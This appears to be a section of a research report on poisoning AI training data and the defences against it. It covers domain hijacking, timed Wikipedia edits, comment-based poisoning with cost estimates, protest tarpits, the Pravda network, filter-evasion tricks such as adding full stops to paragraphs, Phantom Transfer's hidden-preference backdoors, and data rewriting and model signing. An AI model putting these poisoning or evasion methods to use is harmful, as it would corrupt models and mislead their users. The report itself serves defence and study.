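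For most text, deleting the original from the web does not remove copies already archived. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl releases roughly 2 billion pieces of content each month and that later deletions leave past releases unchanged. Some image datasets, however, contain only web addresses and captions, and their users download the images themselves. Deleting an image from the web therefore removes it for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

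Deleting a poisoned page from the web does not repair a model already trained on it. DFRLab researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Because the text came from the weights, the model would have produced it even if RT had deleted the article the day before. DFRLab argues that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model. That may be too pessimistic, but every alternative also requires work on the model itself.

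### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first showed how an outsider could reliably get chosen content into web-scale datasets. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, then studied the effect on the model.

The first method exploits datasets that consist of image addresses and captions. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can serve a different image at the old address, and users of the dataset will download it with the original caption. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000), two large image datasets, for about $60 a year.

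The researchers checked whether anyone still downloaded these old lists. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time.

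They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. One domain in an older dataset had changed hands and now served different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Language models are less exposed to poisoning through expired domains because Common Crawl stores the text of each page. Someone who buys such a domain can poison later crawls but cannot alter the copies already archived.

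The second method is to time Wikipedia edits so that a snapshot captures them. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copy the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same pace every time. An attacker can therefore estimate when the copying will reach article i:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the time the current snapshot starts, which Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, announces as it happens. The part in brackets is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so many well-timed edits would still be in place when the copying program arrived.

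From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for the rate limits and account bans that would stop anyone from vandalizing so many pages, though a real attacker would need to edit far fewer. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for the most exposed was 25.3%.

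Some of this has since improved. Six image datasets now publish hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. They also proposed holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Holding it for a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

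### How much closing comment forms helps

Comments reach far more websites than Wikipedia edits do. The estimate by Graf and colleagues multiplies the share of pages with comment systems by the shares of comments that survive text extraction and filtering:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Site owners and comment platforms control only the first factor. The other two depend on the tools that dataset builders use.

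In the invented case, 2,500 poisoned documents entered the corpus. At these rates, an attacker checking pages at random would have had to examine about 1.9 million. But most of those pages have no comment system, so the attacker would have moved on without posting. The number of comments is much smaller:

2,500 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 63,000 comments

If site owners closed half of all comment forms, the attacker would have to examine twice as many pages, about 3.7 million, to find enough open forms, but would still post about 63,000 comments. Examining the extra pages adds little work, since anyone can search Common Crawl's archive for comment forms, as the researchers did.

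Requiring accounts to comment has the same weakness unless nearly every site does it. In the researchers' larger count, about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If that share holds generally, a monthly crawl of 2 billion pages contains around 15 million such pages. Sites would have to require accounts on more than 99% of them before the attacker had too few places to post 63,000 comments.

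Moderation removes comments that the attacker has already posted. If moderators delete half of them before the crawler arrives, the attacker has to post about 126,000 comments to leave about 63,000 in place. Graf and colleagues also recommend limits on posting speed and tools that flag repetitive comments. Those tools will be less effective against an attacker who uses a language model to word every comment differently.

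A careful attacker might need far fewer than 63,000 comments. The filters accept or reject whole pages, and some of the filters are public, so an attacker could run those first and post only on pages that pass. If every page still passed with the comment added, the attacker would lose only the comments that text extraction drops and would need about 3,500. When Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often, which suggests that the choice of page matters more than the wording.

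The page and comment counts here are calculated from the paper's rates, which come from a simulation on saved pages with one set of filters, so they have the same limits. Graf and colleagues also used Common Crawl as a stand-in for large AI companies' private crawlers, which may visit different pages.

### What protesters have managed to plant

Some people openly feed crawlers poisoned data to protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain appeared in December 2025, and its developer released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Other protesters run tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, a tarpit from January 2025, fills its maze with text from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word based on the words before it.

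Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether any of this reaches training data. They gathered addresses from Reddit and identified eight that people had described as serving such text. They then downloaded every copy that Common Crawl had made of these sites between January and June 2026 and checked the contents. Three sites had contributed 564 distinct documents:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
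|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |

The other five sites contributed no poisoned text to Common Crawl, which shows that protesters can easily fail to deliver their text even when they want crawlers to take it. One site blocked AI crawlers, which also kept them away from the poison. Another built its pages with code that runs in the visitor's browser, which Common Crawl does not run, so it stored an empty page. A third returned only "too many requests" errors. The fourth served normal blog posts, and Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent copy of Poison Fountain.

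All three successful sites belonged to the developers of the tools. The count also excludes two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, because nobody had disclosed them in the Reddit posts. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 documents of generated text from those two sites, far more than from the other three combined.

The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments all taught the same response to the same trigger. Comparing the 564 documents with them is misleading, because the tarpit pages contain nonsense with no common trigger and the 14 Poison Fountain documents contain unrelated errors. Such text is closer to general noise, and 564 documents would be a tiny share of a web corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on it, so its effect is unknown. At least one Nepenthes page did get into FineWeb, a public pretraining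 dataset, and the section on screening covers how such pages pass the filters.

### The case for poisoning as protest

Protesting artists and writers object that AI companies train on their work without permission, imitate their style and threaten their jobs. A website can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers are free to ignore it. Tarpits and false pages can harm a company whose crawlers ignore the request. If only those crawlers see the poison, a company can avoid the damage by obeying the file.

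Some evidence suggests that tarpits waste crawlers' resources. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on a normal site of similar design. The crawler finished the normal site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found more than four new addresses for each page it visited, and it still had over 5,000 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A company can limit this waste by capping the number of pages it takes from each site.

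Evidence that text poisoned in protest damages language models is weaker. The best results come from image generators, where fewer than 100 images altered with the tool Nightshade could corrupt what a model drew for a particular prompt. Later research found that simple steps such as enlarging the images weakened this kind of protection. Protesters who poison text have shown that some of their pages reach an archive and a dataset, but not that any model got worse.

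A further objection is that crawlers that obey robots.txt can also collect the poison. Poison Fountain's feed returns generated text for every address, including the one where a crawler would look for robots.txt. Nepenthes' public site excludes crawlers only from its download folders, leaving the maze open. Operators who install these tools on their own sites could add robots.txt rules that exclude crawlers from the poison, which would strengthen the argument about consent.

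The damage may also fall on the wrong people. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously. Users of these models, who had no say in how the data was collected, could get faulty code or false facts. Protesters can answer that small developers also use work without permission. That is a fair reply if they are objecting to the lack of consent, but not if they want to restrain the largest companies.

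Blocking crawlers avoids most of these problems. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking can miss a crawler that disguises itself, but a site that sends only recognized crawlers to Poison Fountain can miss it too.

### Did the Pravda network change models or only their search results?

State propaganda operates on a much larger scale. The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. A French government agency exposed over 190 of its sites in February 2024, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an estimate that they published 3.6 million articles that year. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the apparent strategy "LLM grooming". Its researchers explain this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks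 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

The term covers both placing text in training data and getting it into the search results that a chatbot reads when answering. Early coverage sometimes confused the two. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training, but the article quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, saying the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data". NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

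DFRLab's audit provides the best evidence for the training route. Common Crawl contained only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt and its published list of pages make it easy for crawlers to copy everything. Developers who use the archive therefore have access to the text, though they may filter it out. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the text, because most of the articles appeared after Llama's training data ended.

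Other propaganda campaigns show that it is hard to predict whether a model will reproduce archived content. RT's article about the laboratories had at least 17 copies in Common Crawl from 2023, and the model reproduced it. A site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, had nearly 10,000 archived pages, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl also archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media. The archived pages that DFRLab checked were missing the article text, because the site loaded it with code that the crawler does not run. Glassbridge's press releases did not depend on such code, and the model could complete one of them almost word for word.

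DFRLab tested a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet turned into an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives, true or false, so even if it reproduces an article perfectly, that does not show that a finished chatbot would present the article's claims as true.

Evidence for the search route is more direct. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims. Of 416 answers, 5% repeated a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, and almost all were in answers to questions about obscure details that reliable news outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and argue that it explains the citations better than deliberate manipulation does.

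Their result is a good reason to doubt that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say. They also criticized NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and counting some answers that labelled the claims as disinformation. But deliberate manipulation and data voids are compatible explanations, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. The test is also weak evidence about training, because a model that had learned a falsehood could repeat it without citing a source. To tell whether falsehoods came from training or search, researchers would have to ask a recent model the same questions with search on and off, and compare its answers with those of a similar model trained without Pravda articles.

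More recent reports mostly concern sources that chatbots cite. The German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the network's German site in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a different, EU-sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). In one case, a model from the French company Mistral used the outlet's own article as its source.

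The studies show that the network's content reaches some answers through search, though seldom in the more neutral tests. Its articles have also reached an archive that many developers train on, but nobody has yet shown that they changed a model's weights.

### What action on the web can achieve

When a chatbot gets a false answer from a search result, removing the page can fix the answer without changing the model. In a data void, publishing accurate information can also help, because the chatbot can then find a better source. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that search companies work with news organizations to fill such gaps in advance.

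The most useful measures for protecting training data take effect before anyone copies the content. If a moderator deletes a poisoned comment before a crawl, it stays out of the archive and every dataset built from it. Changing how Wikipedia takes snapshots would also protect developers who never check their own data. These measures are especially valuable for smaller languages, where an attacker needs less text to dominate a subject and there may be fewer editors to notice.

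Keeping even part of the poison out of the corpus can make later screening succeed. In the invented case, the filter caught 90% of the poison but left 250 documents, just enough for the backdoor. If moderators had deleted half of the poison before the crawl, the same filter would have left 125, too few for the backdoor. An attacker who expected the deletions could post twice as many comments to compensate, but that would also give moderators twice as many chances to notice the campaign before the crawl.

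## Screening the training data before it is used

Screening needs no help from website owners because the developer controls the copies being screened, and it removes a document before any model learns from it. In the invented case, the developer has to find most of 2,500 poisoned documents among 10 billion, usually without knowing what they contain.

### How much poison a filter can miss

Suppose N poisoned documents are in the corpus and T are enough to plant the backdoor. The filter has to leave fewer than T, so the share of the poison that it catches, called its recall, has to meet this condition:

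recall > 1 − T/N

With the illustrative figures of 2,500 poisoned documents and a threshold of 250, the filter must catch more than 90% of the poisoned documents. If the attacker gets 25,000 into the corpus, the filter must catch more than 99%. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for comments, getting 25,000 in would require the attacker to post about 630,000 comments instead of 63,000, which is feasible with automated posting.

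Catching more poison usually means flagging more good text too. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of good documents would discard about 100 million of the 10 billion. Even if it caught 99% of the 2,500 poisoned documents, it would discard about 40,000 good ones for each poisoned one. Checking the flagged documents by hand would be impractical, because at ten seconds each, 100 million documents would take one person about 140 years of full-time work.

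Developers can tolerate losing 1% of a corpus, since they already discard far more than that for low quality. The loss does more harm if the false alarms are mostly in one kind of text, such as technical manuals or pages in a small language.

A developer can also combine filters. If two filters each catch 90% of the poisoned documents and their misses are unrelated, only about 25 of the 2,500 get past both, while the false alarms roughly double. But filters that use similar features tend to miss the same documents, and then the second adds little.

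### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Comparing hashes, the short fingerprints of files, takes the least work of any check. A developer who downloads a dataset's files can compute their hashes and discard any file whose hash doesn't match the one the dataset's builder published. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images there.

A mismatched hash only shows that a file has changed, and most changes are harmless. A website that compresses its images changes all their hashes, and a page's hash changes whenever it gets a new advertisement or comment. The developer loses these files along with the poisoned ones. The check is therefore impractical for live web pages but works well for archives, which stay the same after release. Common Crawl records a hash for each page, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used these hashes to confirm that they were testing exactly what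 the crawler had stored.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. In the invented case, the poison was already on the pages when the crawler arrived, so the archive holds correct hashes for all 2,500 poisoned documents and they all pass the check.

Waiting can help with poison that somebody later removes. Delayed Wikipedia snapshots would work this way, but their text would be slightly older and they protect only a small part of the corpus. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pretraining corpus. For an ordinary archived page, waiting helps only if the developer fetches the page again to check whether its owner has deleted anything.

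### Sources, comments and changes between crawls

Graf and colleagues suggest several checks on text that strangers add to other people's pages. They did not test these checks, so any estimate of their effect is rough.

A developer could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. At the rates that Graf and colleagues found, about 77 million of the 10 billion documents in the invented corpus would come from such pages. If all the poison were on these pages and the developer kept one page in twenty at random, about 125 poisoned documents would remain, too few to create the backdoor. The developer would lose about 73 million documents, or 0.7% of the corpus.

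This is worthwhile as long as the attacker uses open forms, but it does nothing against one who registers accounts or owns the website. To exclude the attacker's own sites, the developer needs their addresses, but public tips reveal only some of them. A blocklist based on the Reddit posts that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched would have missed 88.5% of the generated documents they found in Common Crawl, because no post had disclosed the two Iocaine sites.

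Developers could also keep the pages but have the text extraction tool drop comment sections or send them through a stricter filter. Ordinary filters judge the page as a whole, so they can miss poisoned comments, which averaged only 37.5 words in the simulation. However, dropping all comments would also remove honest discussion, including the users' posts that make up nearly all of a forum page.

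Comparing copies of a page from different crawls can show which comments are new. The developer has to store the older copies and match them to the newer ones, and since most new comments are harmless, the comparison can only select pages for closer inspection. It also misses poison that was already there at the first crawl. It might work better against Poison Fountain, whose text changes completely on every visit, because few legitimate pages change that much, apart from the front pages of news sites.

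### What ordinary quality filters let through

Developers already run quality filters, so any poison these remove takes no extra work. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, rules about features such as length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages with poisoned comments. A filter for English text kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed all three. Much of this protection depends on the attacker posting at random. An attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language filter, and around 14% of the poisoned pages would then get through if the other two filters' pass rates stayed the same.

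Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested filters by running the output of protest tools through their own versions of four public data pipelines, three for web text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and one for code (StarCoder2). The output included 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents from Poison Fountain. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error in 68%. The errors included misused software functions, broken logic and invented facts, such as a news item about a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist.

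StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters remove files with features such as overly long lines or signs of automatic generation, and the poisoned code looks normal in these respects. Filtering reduced the share of faulty code documents only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.2%. The test assumes that somebody uploads the poisoned code to GitHub, because StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories rather than web pages. A tool called Slopinator already automates such uploads.

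The results for text varied much more between pipelines:

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes tarpit, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine tarpit | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb removes real technical documentation even more often than it removes Poison Fountain text, most of which imitates such documentation. Of the removals, 97.2% came from a single rule against pages where too many words have no letters. An attacker could avoid this rule by writing ordinary prose. The figures for unfiltered Common Crawl pages are low mainly because only 28.1% of those pages are in English. Of the pages that pass the language filter, FineWeb keeps 33.2% and C4 keeps 46.8%.

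Formatting had an even larger effect on tarpits. One blogger's homemade tarpit passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time, so the researchers rebuilt its page layout, filled it with their own random text and changed one feature at a time. When every paragraph ended with a full stop, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb, compared with 16.4% when the full stops were removed. DCLM-baseline rejected all the pages either way, so the weakness is limited to particular filters, but anyone can exploit it by adding a full stop to each paragraph.

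This helps explain how a page from the Nepenthes tarpit got into FineWeb. The researchers' version of the pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. One of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 34 captures from the tarpit, so about one should have survived, and the researchers found one. FineWeb's language filter had classified that page's nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence.

Learned quality classifiers did not reliably score true text above false text. A classifier that rates educational value scored Poison Fountain text slightly above FineWeb's pages. The DCLM-baseline classifier, applied directly, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The classifiers give high scores to text that resembles good writing, and software can produce such text with errors in it.

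Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models on the protest tools' output, so the tools may not show how well screening handles attacks that work. The researchers therefore also tested documents from three published attacks that change a model's behaviour. Survival rates for the poisoned documents and their clean originals differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned versions sometimes survived more often. A perplexity filter, which removes improbable text, might improve screening. It caught some documents with a rare trigger word, but the public pipelines in the study don't use one. It would not help against fluent poison, and Poison Fountain text had lower perplexity than FineWeb's pages.

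Deduplication removes repeated poison. It would have removed most captures of the blogger's tarpit, but only 16 of the 525 from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. It also made no difference to the poisoned comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, because their tool compares whole documents and does not count the same comment under two different articles as a duplicate. Comparing paragraphs instead would catch identical comments, but not those reworded by a language model.

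### Language models as reviewers

Since ordinary filters don't check whether a document is correct, a developer might ask a language model to do it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same documents and instructions as their human reviewers. They measured agreement using kappa, a score that is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The humans scored 0.92 among themselves. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

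GPT-5.4-mini found errors in 64.6% of the documents, close to the humans' 68.0%, but it often flagged different documents, and its kappa was only 0.48. The models were better at spotting invented facts and nonexistent functions than faulty logic and misused functions, which a reviewer can often recognize only by following the whole document. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which might agree better with people.

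A good reviewer would also need a lot of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while reading takes about two. A reviewer as large as the new model would therefore add roughly a third to the compute needed for training just by reading the corpus once. Even text with no factual errors may be unsafe, because it can still plant a backdoor.

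### Filtering out a known subject

The job becomes much easier when the developer knows what the unwanted text is about. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. **A word list.** They used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Any document in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, which was the case for 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
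2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The classifier took only 0.83% as much computing as training the model, because the word list had already cleared most of the corpus. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining data.

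They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On tests without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous biology. The models showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. Most of the benefit remained after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering would not protect a chatbot from a false page it finds while searching.

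The experiment also shows that a false-alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable. The strict filter discarded over 8% of the corpus, much of it presumably harmless, and the models still did as well on general tests. In the invented corpus, the same filter would remove 842 million documents.

But nobody in this experiment was trying to get past the filter, and the researchers knew which subject to look for. A developer who had heard that attackers were targeting a particular company could build a word list around its name, but one who knew only that the corpus might contain poison would not know which words to include.

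O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They suspect it works less well on general tendencies such as toxicity, because other experiments that filtered out toxic text did not make models reliably safer. By that reasoning, filtering should work well against backdoors, which a model learns only from the poisoned documents, but less well against a mild bias towards one company, which a model can also pick up from honest text.

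### Phantom Transfer

Some poison may be almost impossible to recognize by reading it. In earlier experiments on subliminal learning, one model wrote sequences of numbers while instructed to love owls, and a second model trained on those numbers began to express a preference for owls too. This generally worked only when both models came from the same original model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works between different models and with ordinary text.

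They told a teacher model to love a target such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 general prompts as briefly as possible. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another language model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining answers look harmless, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is.

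The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers, asked each one about 50 versions of "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. After training on similar answers from a teacher without the special instruction, the models almost never did. After training on the poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 Mini often did, even when the researchers first applied one of eleven defences to the data:

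| Defence applied to the data | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Unusual words, compared with ordinary data | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Unusual words, compared with a clean copy | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Language model looking for suspicious themes | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Language model told how the attack works | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
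| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on examples of this poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Random removal is a baseline, which leaves ten defences. Four of them, including activation clustering and isolation forest, represent each example's meaning as a list of numbers and look for unusual groups or outliers. Each test has only about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be due to chance.

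The classifier completely stopped the Stalin attack, but the researchers had trained it on poison for the same four targets, an advantage that real defenders lack. On this model, paraphrasing cut the success of three of the four attacks by at least half and seemed to make the fourth more successful, though Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal.

The language model that was told about the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The researchers had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers when they made the poison, so a different model might have found more. The same kinds of check worked well on more conventional poison. For example, the word counts and the language model both caught every example containing the trigger "BadMagick".

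Phantom Transfer targets fine-tuning, so it poses a different threat from 250 poisoned documents in a web crawl. By default, every example in its training set was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, unlike that of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken the attack, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would probably do nothing. The danger is greater when a developer fine-tunes on a ready-made dataset of answers that somebody else generated with a model.

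Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, with 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. The teacher reworded the prompts with a hidden liking for Reagan and wrote the answers with a hidden liking for Catholicism. Models trained on this mixture favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither filtering with an informed language model nor paraphrasing stopped the backdoor. Reversing the roles of Reagan and Catholicism worked much less well, so an attacker can't plant whatever combination they choose.

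Since checking the data had largely failed, the researchers tried to detect the damage in the trained models. They asked simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge whether something was wrong with the answers. For the pro-Reagan attack without a trigger, it flagged a problem in 100% of the tests, but it also flagged one in 30% of the tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated system that questions a model over several turns, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Starting an answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting the model finish gave mixed results. The simple questions and the unfinished answers both worked much less well on the backdoored version.

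### Rewriting the text with another model

A developer can have a language model rewrite all of the documents instead of deciding which ones to remove. Some developers already do this to improve the quality of web text. If the rewriter keeps the meaning but changes the wording, a trigger that depends on an exact string may disappear.

Graf and colleagues tested this by putting different kinds of poison into web pages and having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked what was left:

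| Poison | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for obeying harmful requests | 6.7% |
| False or biased claim in normal prose | 65.3% |

In the invented case, rewriting all 2,500 poisoned documents would leave about 30 with random characters, or about 170 with a trigger for harmful requests, both below the threshold of 250. But with 25,000 poisoned documents, about 1,700 would keep the trigger for harmful requests. The attacker could also choose a natural-looking trigger, such as a company's name, which a good paraphrase has to preserve.

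Rewriting helps much less against belief manipulation. A faithful rewriter keeps the false claim that Texas is smaller than California, and it may make a clumsy comment sound like an encyclopedia. Asking it to correct errors as well would make it a fact-checker, with all the problems of the language-model reviewers.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested whether rewriting fine-tuning data protects a model. Before rewriting each training example, they searched a trusted collection for similar harmless examples and showed these to the rewriter as a guide. They tried this against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 74.6% of the prompts containing a trigger. Rewriting with the trusted examples reduced this to 30.7%, while three methods that rewrote without them reduced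 it to between 40% and 43%.

The trusted examples mattered even more for poison without a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, of which 2% taught them to obey harmful requests. The largest model's score on a test of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. Simple paraphrasing did not help (73.3%), but rewriting with trusted examples lowered the score to 33.4%. In a separate test on clean data, this kind of rewriting did not lower any model's average score on seven general benchmarks.

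These are among the better results for any defence that does not need to identify the poison, although the backdoors still worked almost a third of the time. It is also hard to say how much time rewriting would add to pretraining. In the test that Halloran and Bhatt timed, rewriting took 1.13 minutes and increased the total running time by 38.5%, but training went through the data five times. A single pass of ordinary training would have taken about 0.9 minutes. Pretraining usually goes through most of its data only once or a few times, so rewriting everything could increase the running time by far more than 38.5% unless the rewriter is much smaller than the new model.

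A developer also has to trust the rewriter, because it determines the wording of the entire corpus. In Phantom Transfer, teacher models passed on preferences through answers that never mentioned them. Those teachers had explicit instructions to hold the preferences, so an ordinary rewriter may pass on much less. But a poisoned rewriter could spread the poison to clean documents.

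## Securing model weights with standard techniques

Poison that gets past the filters ends up in the weights. The developer seems to be in a stronger position here, because the weights are a file on its own servers, while the poisoned web pages belong to other people. Companies also have long experience of protecting valuable files. A developer might therefore treat poisoned weights as an ordinary security problem and use access controls, signatures, scanners and patches.

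This argument makes four assumptions. They all hold when someone tampers with a finished file, but most fail when the model learned its fault in training:

| Assumption | Someone altered the finished file | The model learned the fault from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the file | Yes, until it publishes the weights | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| Somebody changed the file without permission | Yes | No, the developer's own training run made every change |
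| A good version exists | Yes, the file that training produced | Only if an early enough checkpoint survives |
| The developer can locate the fault | Yes, by comparing the file with the good version | No, there is usually nothing to compare it with |

### Controlling who can change the file

A developer can restrict who may write to the weights, require a second person to approve any change, and log every access. These controls are worth the effort because an attacker who can change the parameters directly can plant a backdoor that is harder to detect and remove, as Lukas and Kerschbaum found with image models. In July 2026 an intruder stole credentials from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

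Access control doesn't stop an attacker who poisons a web page, because the attacker never needs access to the developer's computers. The training program has permission to change every weight, and it learns from the poisoned documents along with the rest. In the invented case, an investigator reading the access logs would find only the expected program writing the expected files.

### Signing and verifying one model

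A hash shows whether a file has changed, but anyone who can replace the weights on a download page can usually replace a hash printed next to them. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer signs the weights with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to forge one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from a coalition of technology companies called CoSAI, explains how to use it.

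1. The signing program calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the tokenizer and the settings. The weights take up 26 gigabytes, so it can split them into parts and hash several at once.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
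4. A user downloads everything and tells the verification program whose signature to expect. The program checks that this developer signed this manifest.
5. The program calculates the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If M is the manifest, s the signature, and h_i the hash listed for file f_i, the model passes only when

Verify(public key, M, s) = true, and hash(f_i) = h_i for every file i

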